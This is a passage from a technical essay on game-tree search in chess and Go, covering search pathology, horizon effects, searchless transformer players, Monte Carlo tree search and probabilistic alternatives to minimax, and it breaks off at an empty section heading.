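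A constant score is a useful sign of a fortress, but it isn't proof. Rybka's scores in the rook ending were just as constant, and those positions were won. Guid and Bratko give another example of a position that looks like a fortress, but White can win by sacrificing two pawns. In its normal mode, Rybka did not recommend the winning move even at 30 plies. When they made it calculate an exact score for every move, the winning move's score kept rising with depth and became the highest at 17 plies. Plain alpha-beta search would have chosen the same move in both modes, so Rybka's normal search probably used some riskier shortcut that skipped the sacrifice.

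### Networks that choose moves without search

The problem returned with neural networks that play without looking ahead. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16 to score about 15 billion moves from 10 million Lichess games. They converted the scores into winning percentages with the Lichess curve and trained networks to predict them. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. To choose a move, the program uses the network to predict the winning percentage after each legal move and plays the move with the highest percentage.

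Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves instead of a score in centipawns, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such mate as a win percentage of 100. They divided the win percentages into 128 equal ranges, with the highest starting at about 99.2 per cent. That corresponds to a score of about +13.2 on the Lichess curve, so +14, +30 and a mate in one all fell into the same range in the training data.

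In completely won positions, the program therefore sometimes played almost at random. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves but played a knight move that led to mate in five. That choice alone would have done no harm, but the program had no record of its earlier moves, so it could start on a different mate at the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues report that the program sometimes drew or even lost games it was winning, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game gets longer.

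Their remedy was to use search in these positions. If the network gives each of its five best moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. They suggest that the problem may also help explain why the network's rating was only 2299 against other programs, since people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and the network has to finish the game. They also suggest two other explanations, that the two groups of players differ and that programs punish tactical errors more severely. They did not test which explanation was right.

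The 100 per cent in the training data is also Stockfish's chance of winning, not the network's. Stockfish can finish a game by searching, and the network learned to value positions as if it could do the same.

More recent searchless networks differ in where their training data come from. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) again uses Stockfish as the teacher. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on games that Leela played against itself with search. It was rated 2374 when it played the move it predicted as most likely, and 2466 when it played the move with the best predicted result. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299 on the same scale. Predicted results can't separate moves that all win for certain, while predicted moves may still reflect the path to the win that Leela's search found. Choosing by predicted result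 was still stronger overall, so any wins lost through aimless play did not outweigh its advantages elsewhere.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) trains the network of Monroe and colleagues further by having it play without search and rewarding it for the game's result. This could help the network make progress toward a win, even though a fast win earns no more than a slow one. If it fails to make progress in a won position and the game is drawn, it loses part of the reward, and training can lower its estimate for such positions.

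That can work only if the training includes endings. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system whose designers saved computing time by leaving the last part of very long games out of the main training data and searching it less. The network often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the game reached its maximum length. Shallow search and missing examples both contributed, so the failure was not caused only by winning chances that were all close to 100 per cent.

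### Leela's estimate of moves left

Search does not remove the problem if the program uses it only to estimate results. In seven pairs of games in the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, White won both games. Stockfish took 62 moves on average to win and Leela took 134, according to *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Part of the difference may be due to the defence, since the two engines were playing against each other.

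Leela's network predicts how many plies remain in the game. Leela can use this prediction to adjust its choice of moves slightly, favouring shorter games when it is clearly winning and longer ones when it is clearly losing. The prediction only estimates the length of games between versions of Leela, whereas a tablebase gives the exact distance under perfect play. The estimate still helps Leela choose between moves that all have a winning chance of nearly 100 per cent.

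### Points and komi in Go

In Go, players surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so a program that maximises its chance of winning often gives away points when it is far ahead.

A program that picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning will choose well if its estimates are accurate, but small differences near 100 per cent are hard to measure. Suppose a program expects to win by 20 points after move A and by 15 after move B, and an expected margin of *m* points gives a winning chance of 1/(1 + exp(−*m*/3)). The winning chances are then 99.9 per cent for A and 99.3 per cent for B. If the program estimates each from 1,000 random games, the difference is only about twice its standard error, so the program will sometimes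 choose B.

One solution, called dynamic komi, is to change the komi during the search. If the program adds 15 imaginary points to the opponent's score, the chances become 84 and 50 per cent, and the difference is about 17 times its standard error. The same method helps a program that is far behind by giving it imaginary points until some moves look better than others. But a program that gives the opponent 15 points estimates its chance of winning by more than 15 points, and the best move for that may be riskier than the best move for winning at all.

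KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds a smaller reward for points to its reward for winning. This reward levels off at large margins, so the program has little reason to risk a win for a huge score, but it may still take small risks. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. One move wins with probability 0.995 and has a points reward of 0.02, for a total of 1.01. Another wins with probability 0.99 and has a points reward of 0.06, for a total of 1.04. The program would choose the second move, although a player who cares only about winning should choose the first.

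### A small cost for every move

A defender of expected utility might reply that these programs have the wrong utility function. Suppose a win in *n* moves is worth 1 − 0.001*n*. The three rook moves in the first example are then worth 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, and a program with perfect values on this scale checkmates at once. The reply is correct for positions like this one, and a mate score has much the same effect.

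Subtracting 0.001 from the result for each move makes a losing player try to lose quickly, because a loss in *n* moves is then worth −1 − 0.001*n*. Multiplying the result by 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> instead avoids this. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the winning player then prefers a short game and the losing player a long one.

But either version can change choices between uncertain outcomes. Suppose one move wins for certain in 40 moves, and another wins in five moves with probability 0.98 and otherwise draws. With a multiplier of 0.999 per move, the first is worth 0.999<sup>40</sup>, or 0.961, and the second 0.98 × 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or 0.975. A player who wants only to win should choose the first. A multiplier closer to 1 corrects this example, but the problem returns whenever the difference in winning chances is small enough.

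A player could avoid all such cases by first comparing the chances of winning and using the length of the game only to break ties. No utility function can represent that rule for every gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires that if a player prefers a quick win to a slow one, and a slow win to a loss, some gamble between a quick win and a loss is exactly as good as a slow win. Under the tie-breaking rule, any chance of a loss makes the gamble worse than a slow win.

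The cost also needs a justification. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* pointed out that organisers award one point for any win. If fast wins mattered, they would award, say, 1.1 points for a win in 90 moves, and Leela would learn to mate earlier. The contributor acknowledged that a user might want to save computing time, and in that case the cost belongs in the user's utility function. Otherwise, programmers add the cost because it helps the program win, which is also why they use heuristic scores.

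Maximising expected utility can favour short wins even without a penalty per move, if the probabilities include the program's own mistakes. Suppose a program has a 0.5 per cent chance at each move of making a mistake that gives up the win. It will succeed 97.5 per cent of the time if it needs five more moves, but only 74 per cent of the time if it needs 60. A player who cares only about the result then has a good reason to prefer the shorter win. However, this calculation requires the program's error rate in different kinds of position, which a table of perfect values doesn't contain.

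Even a program that never makes such mistakes can avoid aimless play if it chooses a complete plan, as Savage's "Look before you leap" principle requires. In the rook ending, a plan that ends in checkmate has a utility of 1, and a plan to move the rook back and forth until the game is drawn has a utility of 0. A program rates the two plans equally only if it chooses one move at a time and assumes it will play well later. With a table of distances to mate, it can carry out the first plan while still choosing one move at a time.

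## How looking ahead magnifies or removes errors in the scores

Real scores contain errors, and a search can either magnify them or remove most of them. Chess programs usually play better when they search deeper, but since about 1980 researchers have known of games in which deeper search leads to worse moves. In some chess positions, too, a program chooses the right move at one depth and a wrong one at the next.

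### Estimates taken at face value

Minimax search does not account for errors in the scores at its leaves. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), the computer scientist Dana Nau wrote that the usual method computes the values of earlier positions "as if the estimated values were correct".

Suppose that all of White's moves are truly worth 0, and that the program's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 pawn. Each score is correct on average, but the program takes the highest one, which probably has a large positive error. The highest score is 0.56 on average with 2 moves, 1.54 with 10, and 2.04 with 30. In a level position with 30 legal moves, the program would therefore show White ahead by about two pawns on average.

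This happens because the average of the highest of several uncertain numbers is never lower than the highest of their averages, and is usually higher. The inequality is reversed for the lowest number. So even if every leaf score is unbiased, the minimax of the scores is usually a biased estimate of the true minimax value. The biases from alternate plies partly cancel. If White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and all four leaves are truly worth 0, then Black's choice lowers the average score of each move to −0.56, and White's choice raises the average result to −0.10.

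The maximum can also be too low, as in the earlier example where White would know more about its two continuations by the time it had to choose. Both effects can occur in the same search.

A bias does no harm if it is the same for every move, since the program only compares moves. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, describe an experiment by Sadikov and colleagues on the ending with king and rook against king. Deeper search could make the scores less accurate yet improve the choice of move, because the bias was similar across the positions the program compared.

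Errors are more of a problem when their sizes differ between moves. Suppose that the true values of moves vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 pawn. A sharp move scores +1.0 with an error of standard deviation *σ* = 2 pawns, and a quiet move scores +0.6 with *σ* = 0.5. The best estimate of a move's true value is its score divided by 1 + *σ*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1.0/5 = 0.20 for the sharp move and 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 for the quiet one. Minimax search chooses the sharp move because it uses the uncorrected scores. If both errors had the same size, the correction would shrink the scores but leave them in the same order.

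### Random scores and mobility

The number of legal moves also affects the bias, and this can help a program. Don Beal and Martin Smith tested an extreme case in *Random Evaluations in Chess* (1994) by replacing the evaluation function with random numbers. Their program still played better when it searched deeper.

Suppose a program looks two plies ahead and gives each leaf a random number between 0 and 1. The opponent has 20 replies to move A and 5 replies to move B. The value of each move is the lowest number among its leaves. The lowest of all 25 numbers is equally likely to be at any leaf, so it comes after A 80 per cent of the time, and the program then chooses B. At three plies the program also tends to choose moves that leave it many options of its own, because the highest of many random numbers is usually higher than the highest of a few.

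So the search rewards mobility, which Shannon's formula gave a weight of 0.1. In chess, the player with more legal moves often has more pieces or better-placed ones. A check also leaves the opponent few replies. The random numbers contain no information about the position, but the number of legal moves does, and the program uses the rules of chess to list those moves.

Better play at greater search depth is weak evidence that an evaluation function is accurate, because some of the improvement would occur even without one.

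### Games where deeper search is worse

Beal and Nau independently discovered search pathology, in which looking further ahead makes decisions worse. Beal's model is simpler than Nau's. As Luštrek describes it in *Pathology in heuristic search*, every position is either won or lost, and the evaluation function mistakes one for the other with the same probability at any search depth.

Zuckerman and colleagues show how such errors pass up the tree when each position has two legal moves. Suppose the program has a chance *e* of giving the wrong value to the position after each move, independently of the other. The chance that a one-ply search gives the wrong value to the present position then depends on how many of the two moves win.

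| Moves that win | Chance of a wrong value | If *e* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | *e*<sup>2</sup> | 1% |
| One | *e*(1 − *e*) | 9% |
| Neither | 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup> | 19% |

If both moves win, the program must score both wrongly to rate the position as lost. If neither wins, one wrong score is enough to make the position look won, so the search nearly doubles the chance of error.

Whether search helps on balance depends on how common lost positions are. In a game with two moves at each position, if 38.2 per cent of positions are lost for the player to move, independently of one another, that share stays the same at every ply. This is because a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and 0.618<sup>2</sup> = 0.382. If the evaluation function is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the value at the root is wrong 11.7 per cent of the time after a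 one-ply search, 14.1 per cent after two plies, 16.0 per cent after three and 19.3 per cent after four.

Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that every game that either player can win should have some parts where deeper search is worse, because every such game has positions in which all moves lose.

A wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong move, so Nau looked at the choice of move directly. He considered trees in which every position where the choice matters has *m* correct moves and *n* incorrect ones. The evaluation function returns one of a finite set of scores, and its errors are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere. Let *D*(*d*) be the chance that a search of *d* plies finds a correct move. Nau proved that, for almost every evaluation function of this kind and all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*,

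lim<sub>*d*→∞</sub> *D*(*d*) = *m*/(*m* + *n*).

As a program searches deeper without reaching the end of the game, its chance of finding a correct move approaches that of choosing at random. Taking maxima removes low scores and taking minima removes high ones, so after enough plies all the moves probably have the same value, and the program has to pick one at random.

### The board-splitting game

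These trees were mathematical constructions, so critics could doubt that any actual game was like them. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same behaviour in a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search.

In its simplest form, the game begins with a square board with a random 1 or 0 in each square. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player cuts the remainder in half horizontally and throws one half away. They continue until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. Otherwise, the other player wins. A game on a four-by-four board takes four moves.

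Nau gave each square a 0.382 chance of containing a 1. In long games, the player who moves last would nearly always have a forced win if the chance were higher, and almost never if it were lower. The evaluation function counts the ones on the remaining part of the board, which is sensible because the player who moves last is more likely to have a forced win when that part has more ones.

He then calculated how often a program would find the right move when one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves to go, a one-ply search was right 58.8 per cent of the time, a five-ply search 56.3 per cent, a nine-ply search 54.6 per cent and a 13-ply search 50.1 per cent, which is hardly better than chance. A 14-ply search was always right, because when only one move remains, counting ones always identifies the winner. In games of up to seven moves, deeper search tended to help.

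### Why chess mostly escapes

Counting ones becomes more accurate near the end of Pearl's game, but the game is still pathological. A one-ply search is right 94.7 per cent of the time with three moves to go, compared with 58.8 per cent with 15 to go. This is evidence against the proposal that deeper search helps in chess because evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of the game. Experts on chess programs also told Nau that they disagreed with this explanation, and chess evaluation functions of the time were notoriously bad at endgames.

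Nau (1983) reports in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* that, for games like Pearl's, Pearl found the evaluation error has to fall by more than half with each additional ply to avoid the pathology. Pearl also found that the pathology disappears if games can end suddenly at any point, so that some of the leaves are finished games with exact values. Chess has such endings, since a player can be checkmated with most of the pieces still on the board.

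Nau's own explanation was that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. If White is a rook ahead, White is still a rook ahead after most moves. In Pearl's game the two halves of a board are independent, so one may be won and the other lost whatever the position was like before.

To test this, he designed a second game with the same board and the same moves. He gave every branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random and put a 1 in a final square if the values on the path to it added up to more than 0. Squares that the players can reach by similar paths therefore tend to contain the same number. He simulated 3,200 games of each kind, with these results 14 moves from the end:

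| Plies searched | Correct moves, independent squares | Correct moves, related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 57.5% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.0% | 98.1% |

The rules and the evaluation function were the same in both columns, so the difference must come from how he filled the board. This is good evidence that similarity can prevent pathology, but it doesn't show that chess positions are similar in the same way or to the same degree.

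The number of legal moves also affects whether looking further ahead helps. In his 1983 paper, Nau let the players cut the board into more than two pieces. With seven moves to go and two choices per move, searching five plies instead of one raised the share of correct moves from 76.2 to 81.1 per cent. With five choices per move, it lowered the share from 59.4 to 53.8 per cent. But in the game with related squares, also with five choices, it raised the share from 96.9 to 99.8 per cent. Having few choices therefore helps to prevent pathology, but it can't be what protects chess, which has about 30 legal moves in a typical position.

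Luštrek offered an explanation based on the scores. His model resembles Beal's, but the true values and the scores are real numbers instead of wins and losses, and each score has a normally distributed error. Deeper search improved decisions in this model even when neighbouring positions had independent values.

An error of a given size in pawns matters less the further a position is from equality. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 pawn, a program gives a negative score to a position worth +0.2 about 42 per cent of the time, but to a position worth +3.0 only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions just after a level one are nearly level, while later ones may be clearly won or lost. A deeper search therefore makes fewer mistakes about who is winning. Luštrek presented this as an alternative explanation to similarity, but it also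 relies on moves changing a position gradually.

He also showed how taking the maximum can reduce error. Suppose that one move is truly worth 0 and another +1, and both scores have a standard error of 1. If the better move's score is far too low, the other score will probably be higher, and the maximum will use that instead. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the maximum is about 0.89, less than the error of either score. This reduction depends on the moves having different values. With two equal moves the typical error stays at 1, and with ten equal moves it rises to 1.65, nearly all of it bias.

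In Luštrek's model, the pathology returns if a program uses too few different scores, because a few plies of maxima and minima leave only two of them. But having many scores is not enough to prevent it. The pathology also occurs in Pearl's game, where a one-ply search with 15 moves to go has thousands of possible scores, because it counts the ones on boards of 16,384 squares.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together. They varied the number of legal moves, the similarity of neighbouring positions and the number of possible scores in artificial games. Pathology was worst in games with many moves, little similarity and few possible scores. They regarded some other proposed causes, including whether players can reach the same position by several routes, as special cases of similarity.

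Zuckerman and colleagues also tested real games and found that pathology was more common than researchers had thought. In two chess endings, deeper search was better overall, but between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological. A program that gains from deeper search on average may therefore still play worse because of it in a particular position. In a modified version of kalah, an African board game, pathology occurred throughout the game if the players had enough legal moves.

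### Captures at the edge of the search

Unfinished exchanges of pieces cause large errors of this kind in chess. Suppose White's knight can take a pawn that Black has defended with a knight and a bishop, and that a white rook also attacks the pawn. Material is level at the start. If both players keep capturing, it changes as follows, counted in pawns from White's side:

| Capture | Material balance |
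|---|---|
| White's knight takes the pawn | +1 |
| Black's knight takes the knight | −2 |
| White's rook takes the knight | +1 |
| Black's bishop takes the rook | −4 |

Suppose also that White could make a quiet move instead, after which Black moves the pawn to safety and material stays level. A program that counts material and searches one ply will take the pawn, because that scores +1. A two-ply search includes the recapture, so the program chooses the quiet move. A three-ply search ends with White's rook taking the knight, which brings the score back to +1, so the program chooses to take the pawn. A four-ply search shows that White would lose the rook by taking the knight. White's best score after taking the pawn is then −2, so the program chooses the quiet move.

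The evaluation function counts the pieces correctly each time, but the score is wrong because it counts them in the middle of an exchange. Because White takes the maximum, the search favours lines that stop just after a white capture, much as it favoured moves whose scores were too high by chance in the earlier example.

The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its normal depth, it keeps looking at captures until none are worth making, and only then relies on the score. The player to move may also accept the current score instead of capturing, since chess does not normally require captures.

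In the example, the program works backwards through the exchange:

1. After three captures, Black can stop at +1 or take the rook and reach −4. Black takes the rook, so the position is worth −4.
2. After two captures, White can stop at −2 or take with the rook, which leads to −4. White stops, so the position is worth −2.
3. After one capture, Black can stop at +1 or take the knight, which leads to −2. Black takes the knight, so the position is worth −2.

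White should therefore not take the pawn, and even a program with a normal depth of one ply can now detect this. Quiescence search follows Shannon's advice to apply the formula only when no exchange is under way. It takes much less computation than a full search to the same depth because most positions have only a few captures.

Quiescence search doesn't help with losses that require quiet moves. Suppose White's bishop has no escape, but Black needs two more moves to win it, one to attack it and one to capture it. A four-ply search reaches the capture and scores the position at −3. White can push a pawn that Black has to take first, which loses the pawn and delays the bishop's capture by two plies. The capture is now beyond the search's depth, so the program counts only the lost pawn and scores the line at −1. It gives up the pawn. On the next turn the search reaches the bishop's capture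 again, and the program may give up another pawn.

Programmers call this the horizon effect, because the program pushes the loss beyond the point where its search ends. A deeper search would show that the bishop was lost anyway, but the same thing can happen again at the new limit. The program compares a line in which the loss has happened with one in which it has only been delayed, and the evaluation function does not account for the loss still to come.

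### Averages that hide the right move

Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of many passes, can have a pathology of its own. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed this with artificial games in which every position is won for one of the players. If the player to move has a lost position, every move loses. If the position is won, one move is sure to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability *γ*, called the critical rate. With *γ* = 0 no one can make a mistake, and with *γ* = 1 every won position has only one good move.

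Suppose *γ* is 1, each position has two moves, and White is winning at the root. The share of positions won for White then depends on White's first move and the number of plies from the root.

| Plies from the root | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The difference halves with every ply. A program that averaged all the positions six plies down could barely distinguish the two moves, even if it knew the true value of every position. Minimax search with the same true values would choose the right move.

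Monte Carlo tree search normally reduces this problem by spending most of its passes on the moves that look best. A constant, *c*, determines how much it explores the others. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, with *γ* = 1 and perfect values, the search is pathological if

*c* ≥ √(*N*<sup>3</sup>/(2 ln *N*)),

where *N* is the number of passes. For 100 passes this requires a *c* of about 330, while programmers usually choose values not far from 1. The theorem therefore covers only searches that explore far more than any sensible program would.

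Their experiments are more relevant to practice. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and let the program make between 10 and 100,000 passes. The leaf scores followed the distributions of Stockfish's scores in won and lost chess positions. With *γ* = 1, more passes led to worse decisions at every value of *c* and every number of legal moves they tried. With *γ* = 0.9, this happened mostly when there were many legal moves and the program explored a lot. With *γ* = 0.5, it almost never happened. Deeper alpha-beta search also led to worse decisions in these games, particularly when *γ* was at least 0.7.

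Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply Stockfish searches to estimate the critical rate in samples of about 20,000 chess positions. The rate was above 0.9, which would be in the dangerous range, in 40 to 50 per cent of positions. As the game went on, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

These figures probably overstate the danger. They come from counting every positive score as a win and every negative score as a loss, with no draws, so a move that changed the score from +0.1 to −0.1 counted as throwing away a win. The study's artificial games also have the same critical rate everywhere, while a chess game can move between forgiving positions and critical ones. The study did not test whether more passes make a chess engine's decisions worse.

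### Mistakes against tablebases

Tablebases make it possible to check this in small endings. Haque and colleagues compared two versions of Leela's network, an early weak one and a strong one, with and without search. Adding up the mistakes that changed the result, in nine kinds of ending with three or four pieces and about 20.7 million positions in all, gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 passes |
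|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search removed about 92 per cent of the weak network's mistakes and 98 per cent of the strong one's. But the weak network with search still made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network without search. This amount of search did not make up for the weak network's poor scores.

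More search passes reduced errors further. In won positions with a king and a pawn on each side, the strong network made a mistake 0.44 per cent of the time without search, 0.010 per cent with 400 passes and 0.0015 per cent with 1,600. These results may not hold for positions with many pieces, because in these endings the search can often reach checkmate or a simple win.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines in endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made a mistake in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. The study set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, which may have weakened it. In four groups of endings, letting both engines search up to 400 positions sharply reduced their mistakes and narrowed the gap between them.

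Some of Stockfish's mistakes without search involved simple captures. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87 per cent of the won positions that Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5 per cent of those it got right. Stockfish's evaluation function is meant to work with a search that resolves captures, so a test without search may exaggerate its weaknesses.

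Haque and colleagues also found positions where a small search made Leela's choice worse. In one, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), so without search Leela chose correctly. But the network's estimate of the result, on a scale from −1 to +1, was higher after the king move (0.146 against 0.105). In searches of up to 1,600 passes, those estimates led Leela to choose the king move. After about 2,200 passes the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 passes Leela played the pawn move again.

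## Searching with probabilities instead of scores

Minimax search treats every leaf score as exact, and since the early 1980s several researchers have tried to design a search that treats them as uncertain. Judea Pearl made the simplest proposal. In a game without draws, the evaluation function returns the probability that a position is a forced win, and the program multiplies probabilities where minimax would take a minimum or maximum.

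### The product rule

Suppose Black can choose between two positions, and White has a forced win in each with probability 0.7. Before Black chooses, White has a forced win only if both positions are won. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while minimax search takes the lower value and gets 0.7. On White's own turn one won position is enough, so the chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. For any number of positions, the product rule is

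*V* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>…*p<sub>n</sub>* on Black's turn, and

*V* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*) on White's turn.

The two rules can prefer different moves. Suppose White must decide which of these choices to give Black:

| Black's options | Minimax | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

A minimax program gives Black the first pair of options, in which both offer a serious chance of escape. A program that uses the product rule gives Black the second pair, in which only one does.

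Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013), in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, explain when each rule is right. (The paper is from 1985, and the online copy is from 2013.) The product rule is right if the probabilities are accurate and independent and nobody makes a mistake after the present move. To meet that last condition, a program that can only estimate positions now would have to play perfectly from the next move on. Minimax is right in the opposite case, where the program will never change its evaluation of a position it has already analysed.

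A real program gains only part of the missing information with each move, so Nau and his co-authors also tested a compromise they called average propagation. If it averages the values from the two rules, as the name suggests, the pairs in the table are worth 0.595 and 0.585, and White gives Black the first pair.

### Results in different games

They compared the three rules in Pearl's game, using 1,600 random boards and games of ten moves. Two programs with the same evaluation function but different rules played each board twice, each moving first once. On most boards the starting order decided both games, so the table counts only the boards on which one program won both.

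| Plies searched | Product against minimax | Average against minimax | Average against product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 53.0% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 63.7% | 62.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| 6 | 61.4% | 73.3% | 71.8% |
| 7 | 55.4% | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 77.4% | 73.7% |

The compromise won at every depth, though its lead over minimax at three plies could be due to chance. The percentages exaggerate the differences in play. At eight plies, the product rule won both games on 223 boards and minimax won both on 101, while neither won both on the other 1,276. The product rule won about 54 per cent of all the games.

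The product rule did even better with an evaluation function that returned the exact probability of a forced win, given certain features of the board. In Nau's version of the game with related squares, the three rules were much closer in performance, and minimax beat the product rule at three and four plies.

In another game, whether the product rule or minimax made better decisions depended on the evaluation function. The players take turns removing a number from either end of a list of ones and minus ones, and the last number decides the winner. Nau (1983), in *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology*, showed that with best play only the two or three numbers in the middle matter. The product rule did better with an evaluation function that counted all the numbers equally. With five moves to go and a three-ply search, for example, the product rule was right 93.8 per cent of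 the time, against 75 per cent for minimax. Minimax did better with a more accurate function that gave extra weight to the middle.

Results from games that people play were also mixed. Nau and colleagues report that a student, Teague, found minimax much better than both alternatives in Othello, but early results in a modified kalah favoured the alternatives.

### When the positions are not independent

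The product rule assumes that each position is won or lost independently of its neighbours. This is reasonable in Pearl's game but much less so in chess, where neighbouring positions resemble each other.

Chi and Nau (2013), in *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, another paper from the 1980s, derived a formula that covers both cases. Suppose White can choose between two positions, and *m* is the one with the higher score. White has a forced win if *m* is won, or if *m* is lost but the other position is won. So

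P(forced win) = P(*m* is won) + P(*m* is lost) × *r*,

where *r* is the chance that the lower-scoring position is won when *m* is lost. Chi and Nau called *r* the rate of heuristic flaw, because in such a case the evaluation function has put the two positions in the wrong order.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for *m* and 0.6 for the other position. If the evaluation function never makes this kind of error, *r* is 0 and the formula gives 0.7, the same as minimax. If the positions are independent, *r* is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, the same as the product rule. If *r* is 0.2, the formula gives 0.76, so neither minimax nor the product rule gives the right probability.

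Chi and Nau expected the product rule to do better in games with a higher *r*. They tested this on small kalah boards with three versions of the rules. Under the standard rules, some moves give the player another turn, and the game ends early if a player has no move. The table counts only the boards on which one program won both games, and shows the percentage of these that minimax won.

| | No early ending | Standard rules | No extra turns |
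|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated *r* | 0.230 | 0.263 | 0.295 |
| 2 plies | 58.3% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| 3 plies | 84.2% | 65.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 plies | 54.6% | 38.6% | 41.9% |
| 5 plies | 79.2% | 52.0% | 42.1% |
| 6 plies | 63.4% | 41.6% | 33.7% |
| 7 plies | 70.3% | 42.1% | 39.6% |

Minimax did best in the version with the lowest *r*, at every depth. The other two versions fit the prediction at four depths out of six. Three versions of one game are not much evidence, though. Chi and Nau also stopped each contest once they had at least 100 such boards and a significant difference, which makes chance differences look significant too often.

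Chi and Nau's formula still suggests why minimax works well in chess. They imagined two positions that are identical except that White has an extra knight in one of them. If White is lost even with the knight, White is almost certainly lost without it. So *r* is close to 0 for such a pair, and taking the higher value loses very little.

The product rule also loses most of the savings of alpha-beta search. The program can drop one of White's moves once the product over Black's replies falls below the value of another move, since further factors can only lower it. But deeper in the tree, almost every value affects the result. In the earlier six-ply example with 30 moves per position, alpha-beta search needs to evaluate as few as 53,999 leaves, while the product rule requires 24.3 million for just the first of White's moves it searches.

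### Error-minimising minimax

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) describes a program that keeps the win and loss values of minimax but also calculates how likely each value is to be wrong. The program applies its evaluation function to every position it passes through, not only to the leaves. It then compares the result with the value from the search and keeps whichever is less likely to be wrong. This should let it ignore a deeper search in the parts of the tree where search pathology occurs.

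Suppose the evaluation function rates positions as won or lost and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. White has two moves, B and C, and Black has two replies to each.

1. After B, the program rates both of Black's replies as won for White. If either rating is wrong, Black can escape, so the search has a 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 19 per cent chance of error. The evaluation function also rates the position after B as won for White, with a 10 per cent chance of error, so the program uses 10 per cent.
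2. After C, the program rates one reply as won for White and the other as lost, so Black appears to win. This is wrong only if the second rating is wrong and the first is right, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. This is below 10 per cent, so the program uses the search result.
3. White therefore appears to win by playing B. This is wrong only if the value of B is wrong and the value of C is right, which has a chance of 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1 per cent. Without the direct evaluation of B it would be 17.3 per cent.

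The method wastes some information at B, where the search and the direct evaluation agree. If their errors were at all independent, the agreement should make the program more confident than either result alone. Frank's *Rational partial state-graph search* describes a system by Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer that does use the evaluations of intermediate positions as further evidence.

Wilson and his co-authors tested their method on 10,000 boards of Pearl's game. When the evaluation function was wrong at random 10 per cent of the time, their method was the only one of the three whose decisions did not get worse as the search went deeper. With the usual function, which counts ones, the product rule did slightly better than their method, but their method still beat minimax. The ranking was much the same in the game with related squares.

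Wilson and colleagues doubted that the method would transfer easily to other games. Errors in a real evaluation function tend to occur together. An engine that misjudges a fortress, for example, will usually misjudge the positions after the next few moves too, so several wrong scores can agree. There is also no obvious way to work out the error rate of a real evaluation function, and they knew of no way to prune the tree as alpha-beta search does.

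### A range of possible values at each leaf

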